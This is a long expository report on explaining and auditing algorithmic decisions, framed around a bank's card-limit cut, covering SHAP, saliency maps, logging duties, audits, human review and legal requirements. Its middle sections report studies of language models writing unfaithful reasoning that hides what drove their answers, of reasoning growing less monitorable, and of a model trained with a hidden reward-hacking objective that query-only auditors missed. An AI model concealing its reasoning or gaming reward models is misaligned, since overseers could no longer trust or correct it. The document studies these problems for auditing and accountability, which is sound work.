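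Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times for each person on an unchanged model, each time drawing 100 new reference cases, a number commonly used in SHAP's own tutorials. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with one type of neural network, the top factor differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between two runs. At that rate, a bank that ran SHAP twice for the same customer would often produce two letters giving different main reasons. Explanations were much more stable on two smaller datasets, about German credit and diabetes, where the usual top factor stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Explanations could vary between runs even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

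One remedy, replacing the random sample with a few typical cases, made the runs agree much better, but the top three factors often differed from those obtained with the full reference data. A bank could also fix the software's random numbers so that it always got the same list, but this wouldn't make the letter more accurate.

### Checking an explanation by changing the game

Saliency maps pose a similar problem for systems that act on images. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 published claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then formed three hypotheses of their own from saliency maps and tested them by changing the games:

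- In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel.
- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the score harmed the agent's play by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed much the same.
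- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to stand out on the map. Measurements showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting.

Three hypotheses about two games are too few to show how many of the 46 claims were false, but they show that a convincing saliency map can suggest a wrong explanation of an agent's behavior. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

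*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied the same kind of test to SHAP. It compared the importance SHAP gave to each of 116 features, which are recognisable patterns in a language model's internal activity, with the measured effect of changing that feature. The correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.28. Whether SHAP rated a feature as raising or lowering the output had no significant relation to the direction of the measured effect. An error of direction could be worse for a refused borrower than no explanation, because she might change the wrong thing.

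### When the explainer has something to gain

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations made after the event cannot protect people whose interests conflict with the explainer's. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An algorithm works with a coarse and incomplete description of the world, which limits the explanations available.
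2. Even within that description, no single explanation is the true one.
3. Whoever provides the explanation can therefore choose among several.
4. A provider who wants to avoid challenges will choose one that the affected person cannot contest.

The credit table illustrates the last two steps. The bank could use the 30 per cent baseline and blame the customer's high use of credit, which she can hardly deny. With the 70 per cent baseline, it would have to blame her late salary, which she could explain by her change of job. The bank could choose the 30 per cent baseline without falsifying anything or building a disguised model like Slack's.

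The argument is weaker where the people giving and receiving the explanation have the same interests. An engineer looking for a fault in her own shuttle has no reason to prefer a flattering explanation. A regulator could also prescribe the method and the baseline in advance. This would stop the bank from choosing a convenient comparison after a complaint, but the bank could still defeat the method by disguising its model.

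### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using models that people can read, instead of explaining black boxes afterward. If a lender adds up points for six factors, the sum is both the decision rule and its explanation, so nobody has to check whether a second model imitates the first correctly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

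The evidence is mixed on the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate. In criminal justice, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, with 67 per cent accuracy against 65. In credit, however, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015 and found that several complex ones beat logistic regression, the weighted sum that lenders traditionally use. The performance lost to modular training in the grid worlds also varied from task to task.

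The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model therefore has to be measured for each use. If a readable model made one more mistake per 100 decisions, a bank with 100,000 customers would make 1,000 more mistakes at each review. But customers and staff could find some mistakes that they would never notice in an unreadable model. London's argument for choosing the more accurate system is much stronger for a treatment policy, where a mistake may kill a patient, provided a trial has shown that the system is more accurate.

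A readable model also leaves some questions open. If the bank's rule for cutting limits came from reinforcement learning, a customer would still need an explanation of the reward, even if the rule fitted on one line.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. This text is a faithful explanation only if the written steps correspond to what produced the answer. It seems like the most natural explanation because anyone can read it and it comes before the decision, but these features don't show that it is faithful.

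Early tests gave reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes work from 2023 in which models took their answers from superficial cues in the question and then wrote reasoning that rationalised them. In other experiments, models could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it.

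In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Another study found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this study tested only one kind of hint.

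Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions. It looked for contradictions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models again did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

Some researchers object that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent, not what happens inside it. Consistency still matters to a person affected by a decision. Suppose a bank used such an agent to review complaints, and it upheld the customer's cut, citing her "irregular income". If the agent reversed its decision when staff changed only her name, its written reason would be incomplete at best, whatever had happened inside the network.

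*Lie to Me* also separates "monitorability" from faithfulness. Reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its model, had become less monitorable. A deployer that relied on reading an agent's reasoning would then need other evidence, such as records of what the agent did and tests with altered inputs.

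### Tests an explanation should pass

Mittelstadt cites a definition under which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs. To test explanations this way, a bank could give one group of reviewers the files with the explanations and another group only the files, then ask both to predict decisions in new cases. If the first group does no better, its members have not learned from the explanations how the system behaves.

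Asking reviewers whether they like the explanations is a poor way to test them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, using eight variants of Shapley values. No variant reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Several variants made the reviewers more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by up to 58 per cent.

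**Intervention.** If the late salary mattered most, changing it should alter the decision more than changing other facts does. Analysts can remove the inputs an explanation names and see how much the output changes, or keep only those inputs and see whether the output stays the same. The two checks can conflict. Suppose a recent default and a low income are each enough for a refusal, and the letter names only the default. The letter passes the second check because the default alone still produces a refusal, but it fails the first because removing the default changes nothing.

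*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) confirms that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations differently. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when a test removes part of the input, the result also depends on what replaces it. A developer should therefore choose the measure and the replacement before seeing how the explanations rank. The same precaution applies to tests that alter a network's weights.

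The bank should test whether an explanation is stable by running the software several times with different samples and reporting how often the main reasons change. If two factors regularly swap places, the letter should give both. Agreement between runs is not enough to show that the explanation is true, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

Researchers can test an explanation method by building a model whose rule they know and checking whether the method finds it. Slack's team built a model that based its decisions on race alone, and LIME and SHAP failed to find that rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of small tests of this kind, similar to the tests programmers write for individual pieces of software.

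Success on a small model may not carry over to the bank's own system. The bank could train a copy of that system to cut limits whenever a made-up marker appears in a file, then check whether the method finds the marker. If it doesn't, the bank should not use the method to write letters to customers. Even if the method finds the marker, the bank needs to test individual letters by intervention, because a single marker is much easier to find than a rule that depends on a combination of income, debt and time in a job.

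## Who can check a justification, and with what records?

The bank's reviewer can test an explanation of the March cut only if the bank kept what the decision depended on. For one decision by a system trained by reinforcement learning, the record needs at least six items:

| Item | Entry for the March review | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, as the system received it | Late salary, 85% of limit in use, one default | Whether the system used a false fact that staff have since corrected |
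| Exact policy version | Version 14, with the software that prepares the data | Which learned rule applied |
| Random draws | 0.031, then 0.72 | Whether the system was exploring |
| Component values | Expected default losses, fees and so on for each action | What the bank hoped to gain |
| Alternatives considered | Keep €4,000 or cut to €1,500 | Whether a smaller cut was possible |
| Human change | None | Who set the final limit |

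Suppose version 14 assigned a value of €12 to keeping this customer's limit and €9 to cutting it. It explores whenever the first random draw is below 0.05, and then cuts if the second is above 0.5. With the full record, the reviewer can repeat the calculation and see that the system cut her limit as an experiment. If the bank lost only the two draws, rerunning the same version on the same data would give "keep". The reviewer could not tell whether the mismatch came from a random experiment, an employee's unrecorded change or a wrong version number.

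The reviewer could recalculate the component values from the input and the version, but saving them is still worthwhile, because a mismatch between the saved and recalculated values would show that another entry is wrong. The alternatives can take up far more space. For example, to re-examine why a ride-hailing driver did not get the nearest passenger, a platform would need the position of every waiting rider and free driver at that moment.

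### What the AI Act requires developers to log

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. This duty does not yet apply, because lawmakers postponed it along with the Act's other high-risk rules.

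Article 12 lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit or hiring systems, developers must decide which events to log. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each output, giving every dataset an identifier, and numbering training runs so that a developer can reconstruct how a model was produced. Following these suggestions does not ensure that the random draws are recorded.

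*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and software work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to the software and oversee it. A log might show that an employee approved a cut at 10.42, but not whether she opened the customer's file first.

The Act generally requires developers and deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, compared with three years for compliance records in Colorado. An applicant rejected in March might therefore learn in October that software had ranked her, and find that the employer had lawfully deleted the log.

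### Committing to a rule in advance

Whoever runs a system can usually edit its logs, so a complete record may still be false. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way for an organisation to prove which rule it applied without publishing the rule. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. Applied to the card limits, it could work like this:

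1. Before the review, the bank takes the file containing its policy, m, and a long random number, r. It calculates c = H(r, m) and publishes c. H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to the policy, or find a different file that gives the same c.
2. At the review, the bank makes similar commitments to each customer's data and to the result.
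3. It issues a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result.
4. If a customer sues, the bank gives the court the files and the random numbers. The court repeats the calculation and compares the strings.

The random number r prevents guessing. The result can only be "keep" or "cut", so without r an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched.

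If every customer's proof refers to the same c, the bank applied one rule to all of them and fixed that rule before the review. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and they stress that it does not make the rule a good one. A policy that profits from late fees would pass if the bank applied it consistently. The customer blamed for a stranger's default would also receive a valid proof, because the commitment to her data shows which data the bank used but not whether they were true.

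Fixing a rule in advance gives less protection to people the decision-maker already knows. A rule that added weight to one postcode, gender and birth month could single out one person, and a bank knows all three for its existing customers. Zero-knowledge proofs can help by also showing that a policy uses only certain inputs, or that a result would have been the same for someone of another gender. But they can only show properties that someone has thought to ask about.

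Random draws need protection too. When the system in the example rates keeping a limit above cutting it, it still cuts the limit in 2.5 per cent of cases. An employee who wanted to cut a particular customer's limit could rerun the review until it did so. They would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting a cut within 100 attempts, and the final record would look regular.

The US diversity visa lottery offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. According to Kroll and colleagues, its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. They recommend generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, or seed. The organisation running the draw would derive the seed from several sources, such as a public random number, a secret value it had committed to earlier, and an applicant identifier that the organisation cannot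 change. It could then repeat the draw without having been able to choose the result.

An organisation can still destroy the file or publish a commitment that it cannot open. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, and could assume that the missing file would have counted against the organisation. The proofs can also take a lot of computation. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a related design for government records, in which the public can audit compliance with secret rules and nobody can back-date an entry.

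### What auditors learn from each kind of access

A commitment cannot reveal a fault that nobody has looked for, so somebody has to examine the system itself. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor could learn about the card limits |
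|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Whether changing only a customer's age changes her limit |
| White-box | Examine and alter weights and internal activity | Which parts of the network respond to age, and what happens without them |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, design documents and internal tests | Why the bank rewarded late fees, and whether anyone objected |

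A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. A system with ten inputs that each take 20 values has about 10 trillion possible input combinations, so an auditor who tries a million will test about one in 10 million of them. Auditors with white-box access can search directly for inputs that cause failures by using the network's gradients, which show how small changes in each input would change the output. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

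White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss a language model that might flatter its users' political views. If classifiers fail to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of inoffensive answers. It is not conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed.

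*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor's queries show how the actual system behaves, whereas a document may describe the system its developers meant to build. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want the other kinds of access in addition to queries.

A 2025 experiment supports them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the models that score answers during training, then asked four teams to find that objective. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One team's failure is limited evidence, and the experiment does not show whether access to the weights or to the data explains the other teams' success.

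Developers often resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks, much as Dun & Bradstreet resisted disclosing its formula. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the weights. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

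Access to records does not help if no one does an audit. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The others may still have been complying with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

### California's register of auditors

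California has since started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a public register of them and, according to CIO Dive, a companion law on independent organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the terms of the register. The state must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors must give the audited company a signed report, and may not take on an audit if they have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

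An early draft would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could negotiate for a job with the company a week after finishing.

A summary of an early draft by the California State Assembly defined a covered audit as one that another state law requires. Under that definition, the register controls who may audit but does not require any company to be audited. CalMatters' summary also mentions no minimum level of access, so a registered, independent auditor might still have to rely on queries alone.

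### Can human reviewers do what the law assumes?

European, Canadian and Colorado law all rely on human reviewers to catch mistakes in individual cases. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore give agencies cover to use faulty algorithms, because an official appears to be in control and can take the blame.

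Workload is part of the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. But overruling the software more often would not necessarily help. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 cuts and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones corrects 30 and misses 20. If she also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones, she adds 38 errors, and the bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50.

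Overrides can also be biased. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation could help a reviewer notice a mistake or make a mistaken recommendation more convincing. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. A sound AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, and the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Some of the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features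 such as bone density, which should have alerted the clinicians to a problem.

Newer experiments suggest that reviewers' accuracy depends a lot on whether they see the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) asked people to check factual claims with an AI assistant, and examined cases in which the AI was not very confident. Displays that included the AI's verdict helped most when it was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Only showing the AI's evidence without its verdict improved accuracy when the AI was right, to 79.3 per cent, without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

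*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 wrongly. Seeing its answers made people much more accurate on the 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76, where they adopted the wrong answer more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers.

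A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People missed small errors with serious effects when they read the usual log of steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and became more confident, but were no more accurate.

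The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Courts can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, after checking that the claim meets certain requirements. People who used an AI assistant for these checks caught most of its wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than the wrong advice they followed hurt them. The assistant outperformed unaided people on every requirement, so following it was usually a good policy. In the study of 122 questions, the AI was wrong more often than right.

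Explanations seem to work best when checking them is easier than doing the task. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when a maze was hard but the explanation was easy to check. A reviewer can check "one default in January" against the lender's original record in a few minutes, but she has no comparable way to check "cutting has the higher expected value".

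### When review works

That check requires independent information. A reviewer who sees only the file the system used will find the stranger's default there and agree with its decision. She needs the original loan record or the customer's account.

She also needs time and real authority. At 200 cases an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to open a second record. Her authority is weak if she must write a justification whenever she disagrees with the system but can agree with one click, or if her manager counts disagreements against her.

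Another safeguard is to have people decide before they see the system's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs that made people think first. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A bank that chose its review software based on staff preferences might therefore pick a less effective version.

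Some systems make decisions too fast for staff to review each one. When a dispatch system matches riders and drivers every few seconds, staff can only look for patterns afterwards and correct some of the harm.

Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to produce evidence that their reviewers can do the job and to submit it to public scrutiny. One way to get such evidence is to plant known errors among the real cases. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A bank could insert 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into a month's reviews, count how many its staff reverse, and cancel any they miss before they reach a customer.

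## Which inspection result answers which duty?

A bank that has kept full records and tested its reviewers still has to choose what to tell the customer, what to show the reviewer and what to file for the regulator. Component values, counterfactuals and module tests may all describe the March cut accurately, but each gives different information about it. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product safety. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide those properties, especially correctness and confidence estimates.

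### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) calculated how well explanation methods match the Act's requirements. They took ten widely cited methods that work on any model and scored each from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 on seven properties. They then decided which properties the different articles of the Act require. For Article 86, which gives the affected person a right to an explanation, they treated four properties as mandatory and a fifth as partly required.

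SHAP and Anchors show how the scoring works. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule whose conditions, when met, almost always lead to the same output whatever the other inputs are. An example is "if the salary was late and the customer uses more than 80 per cent of her limit, cut the limit".

| Property | Category | Weight for Article 86 | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 4 |
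| Omits no input that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stays the same after trivial changes | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Is short | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The method divides each mark by 5, takes a weighted average within each category, and then averages the three categories. For SHAP, this gives:

- Faithfulness: (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.00
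- Robustness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80
- Complexity: 0.60
- Mean: 0.80

For Anchors:

- Faithfulness: (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70
- Robustness: (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33
- Complexity: 1.00
- Mean: 0.68

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 because its brevity makes up for having the lowest possible mark for stability, a property the researchers consider mandatory. A bank that followed the ranking could run Anchors twice on the same unchanged file, get two different rules, and send the customer either one. Requiring a mark of at least 3 for every mandatory property would prevent this, and only SHAP and a related method, RuleSHAP, would then qualify for Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that lawyers and engineers agree on minimum thresholds, but their formula doesn't include any.

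The marks are also less certain than two decimal places suggest. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then reviewed the literature and changed every one. A sensitivity test shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2 without changing the order of the methods, but it did not vary the marks. SHAP's mark of 4 for stability is doubtful, since Hwang and colleagues found that the factor SHAP ranked highest often changed between runs on one credit dataset. If that mark were 1, SHAP would score 0.667 and fall just below Anchors, which scores 0.678.

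SHAP also ranks first for the instructions and human oversight in Articles 13 and 14, and for the technical documentation in Article 11. These duties serve readers with very different needs, so a ranking that puts the same method first each time does little to help a bank distinguish between the duties. However, the researchers recommend simpler rules or decision trees for presenting SHAP's results to some of those readers. They also warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods they scored.

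None of the ten methods was designed for reinforcement learning, so neither a breakdown of action values nor a test that disables a module has a score.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to act as legal advisers to a fictional bank that had used a learned model to refuse a loan, and to judge its explanations. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

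Everyone saw global SHAP, which shows how much each input matters across all customers. Each expert also saw two of three local methods. Local SHAP divides up the result for one applicant, DiCE gives several counterfactuals, and LORE gives a rule for the decision together with a rule that would have led to a different one. The answers varied with the purpose of the explanation:

| Method | Experts | Clear to an ordinary customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful? |
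|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | Firmly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | No or unsure | Opinions varied |

DiCE did best for contesting a decision, but the experts did not think it could show whether the decision was lawful. One said it let a customer check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. Another thought it would satisfy customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination. The experts gave much the same answers whether the model was right or wrong to refuse the applicant.

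State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' view of compliance depended on how far an explanation let people exercise their rights. In two interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification to the explanation. One expert said that most of these methods do not provide the arguments a person would want to make.

The study is small, and only four people judged LORE. Most participants were academics from the researchers' own networks, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading. The researchers also told the experts to assume that the bank was truthful, which removes one of the main reasons for distrusting an explanation. Even so, the results show why a bank should not be too reassured by SHAP's high score for Article 86. The score measures SHAP's technical qualities, but the experts were divided on what a refused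 applicant could do with the chart.

### The card limit, from motive to norm

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, start from the law and choose the method afterwards. They work in three layers:

1. Find out which legal rules apply and what the explanation is for, then choose a method.
2. Check the explanation's technical qualities, and whether it is truthful, intelligible and easy to obtain.
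3. Return to the law and ask what is still missing.

One of the technical qualities is fidelity, which they measure as the share of cases in which the explanation and the model give the same result. If a stand-in model agrees with the bank's system on 95 per cent of 100,000 accounts, 5,000 customers would get an explanation that predicts the wrong decision for them. An average can also hide differences in fidelity between groups, so the three researchers list these as a separate concern. The stand-in might agree with the system for 97 per cent of long-standing customers but only 80 per cent of recent immigrants.

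To the distinction between motivating and normative reasons they add a third kind, the facts that produced the result. A bank has to deal with all three when it explains a cut. Suppose its system values the parts of the decision as follows:

| Component | Cutting minus keeping |
|---|---|
| Avoided default losses | +€90 |
| Lost interest | −€40 |
| Risk that she closes the account | −€20 |
| Servicing costs | +€5 |
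| Total | +€35 |

The drawbacks add up to €60, and the avoided losses outweigh them even without the servicing costs. The shortest sufficient explanation is therefore that the bank expected to lose less money by cutting her limit. If the developer trained the components on the same future actions, this accurately describes the bank's motive. But the same explanation would apply to almost every customer whose limit the system cuts. An American lender that gave it as the principal reason would be hardly more specific than one that cited its internal standards, and a European customer would not learn which of her data affected the decision.

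To find the facts behind the €90, the reviewer can change one entry in her file at a time and rerun the version of the policy that made the decision:

| Change to her file | Avoided losses | Total for cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €90 | +€35 | Cut |
| Salary arrived on time | €70 | +€15 | Cut |
| She uses 60% of her limit, not 85% | €62 | +€17 | Cut |
| No default in January | €40 | −€15 | Keep |
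| Salary on time and 60% use | €42 | −€3 | Keep |

The default matters most, and removing it is the only single change that would have prevented the cut to her limit. The third row shows why the reviewer has to rerun the whole system, not just the default component. With a smaller balance she would pay less interest, so the bank would lose only €30 of interest, instead of €40, by cutting her limit. If he had ignored this, he would have calculated a total of +€7.

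The table contains two true counterfactuals, and the bank could send either. If it told her that she would have kept her limit had her salary arrived on time and her balance been lower, she might pay down her card and never find out about the default. "Without the default in January, we would have kept your limit" is more useful because it changes less, names the fact with the largest effect, and gives her something she can check. But it describes only the March decision, not what the current version of the policy would do.

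The bank should also say how reliable the forecast is, because a chart of the components would not show this. Fresz and colleagues find current methods inadequate on this point. Suppose the bank's forecasts of avoided losses for similar customers are typically wrong by €50. The total in favour of cutting is only €35, so the bank could easily be mistaken about which choice is better for its own profits.

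The remaining step is to find the norm that permits the cut. Say the card contract lets the bank reduce a limit after the customer defaults on a loan. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe a way of setting out past legal cases that suits this dispute. It uses one rule for each side, both of which can be defeated, and a third rule that decides which side prevails:

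1. A default in the customer's file permits a cut.
2. A default that belongs to somebody else does not.
3. If both rules apply, the second prevails.

The customer can win by showing that the loan was someone else's. No inspection of the network would reveal the second and third rules, because the system treats every default in a file as the customer's own. The bank's lawyers have to supply those rules from the contract and the law. If the loan is hers, the contract permits a reduction, but she can still ask why the bank cut her credit by €2,500 when the system had considered no smaller reduction.

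A letter based on all this could read: "We reduced your limit mainly because our records show that you defaulted on a loan in January. Without that entry, we would have kept your limit at €4,000. Your card contract allows us to reduce a limit after a default. If the loan is not yours, please tell us. An employee who can restore your limit will then check the lender's original record."

The component values do not appear in the letter, although the bank needed them to write it. The reviewer should see them, and so should the customer if she disputes the forecast.

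### Matching tools to duties

None of the three matching studies connects inspection tools for reinforcement learning to legal duties. The table below is therefore our own reasoning, based on the evidence about each tool. No court or regulator has endorsed it.

| Duty | Question asked | Suitable tool | Required test | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual notice | Which facts about me led to this? | Changes to the inputs behind the largest component, and a counterfactual | Rerun the saved policy with each fact changed | The facts may be false, or a poor reason for the decision |
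| Contesting a decision | Was it wrong, and under what rule? | All the component values, the source data and the rule relied on | Check disputed facts against original records, then rerun the decision | No tool can supply the rule or decide whether an exception applies |
| Human oversight | Should I override this recommendation? | Component values with their usual error, and evidence from outside the file | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch | Reviewers may lack time or authority, and may miss unfamiliar errors |
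| Technical documentation | What does the system optimise for, and how do its parts interact? | The definition of the reward, component values across many cases, and module tests | Compare disabling a module with disabling random groups of the same size, and check results for different groups of people | It records the designers' choices but cannot show that they are acceptable |
| Judicial review | Did the authority have the power to decide this, and on what grounds? | A complete record of the decision, with a legal basis for each factor | Replay the decision and look for factors without a legal basis | The learned rule may have no equivalent in legal language |
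| Safety approval | Is the system safe enough in the stated conditions? | Searches for failures, with module and input tests to explain them | Run enough independent trials, including rare cases, and monitor the system in use | Some failures are too rare to test, and conditions change |

The same explanation can meet the duty in one row but not the duty in another. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) states that an administrative decision should include all its factual and legal grounds. This lets the recipient understand it and act, and lets the body that hears a challenge check its legality. Article 86 of the AI Act asks only for the "main elements" of a decision, so Sovrano and colleagues do not require a complete explanation under it.

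Suppose a welfare office uses a model with 40 inputs to stop a woman's benefit. Its letter lists the four inputs that mattered most, which together account for 90 per cent of the difference between her score and the threshold. A short list is easier for her to read and might be enough for Article 86. But if her nationality were among the other 36 inputs and accounted for 2 per cent, the letter would omit a ground that could make the decision unlawful. A court reviewing the decision would therefore need the whole list.

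When a court itself uses such a system, the judge must also answer the parties' arguments, which a list of weighted inputs cannot do. If a defendant argues that his earlier conviction was overturned, the judge must respond to that point, even if the software accurately reports how much weight it gave the conviction. For this use, Prajescu and Confalonieri favour explanations built from arguments and counterarguments, though they list testing in real judicial settings as an open challenge.

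Module tests appear under technical documentation and safety approval but not under individual notice. A bank might learn that disabling one module reduces the number of cuts by 70 per cent across its portfolio. A regulator could use that result, especially if disabling random groups of neurons had much less effect, but a customer could learn nothing from it about her own account. The scoring framework supports this division because, before any scoring, it separates methods that explain single decisions from those that explain the whole system, and methods that work before a decision from those that work after it. A module test describes the whole system in advance, so it would fit Article 11 but not Article 86. A breakdown of one decision's components would fit Article 86, and the same breakdown across thousands of accounts could go into the technical file.

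In a safety case, inspection usually provides supporting evidence. Suppose engineers disable the part of a shuttle's network that responds to pedestrians, and the shuttle no longer brakes at the crossing. They have shown that braking there depends on that part, which could help them find the cause of a failure. But they still need trials with enough wheelchair users to learn how often the intact shuttle fails to brake for them, and inspection cannot make up for poor results in those trials.

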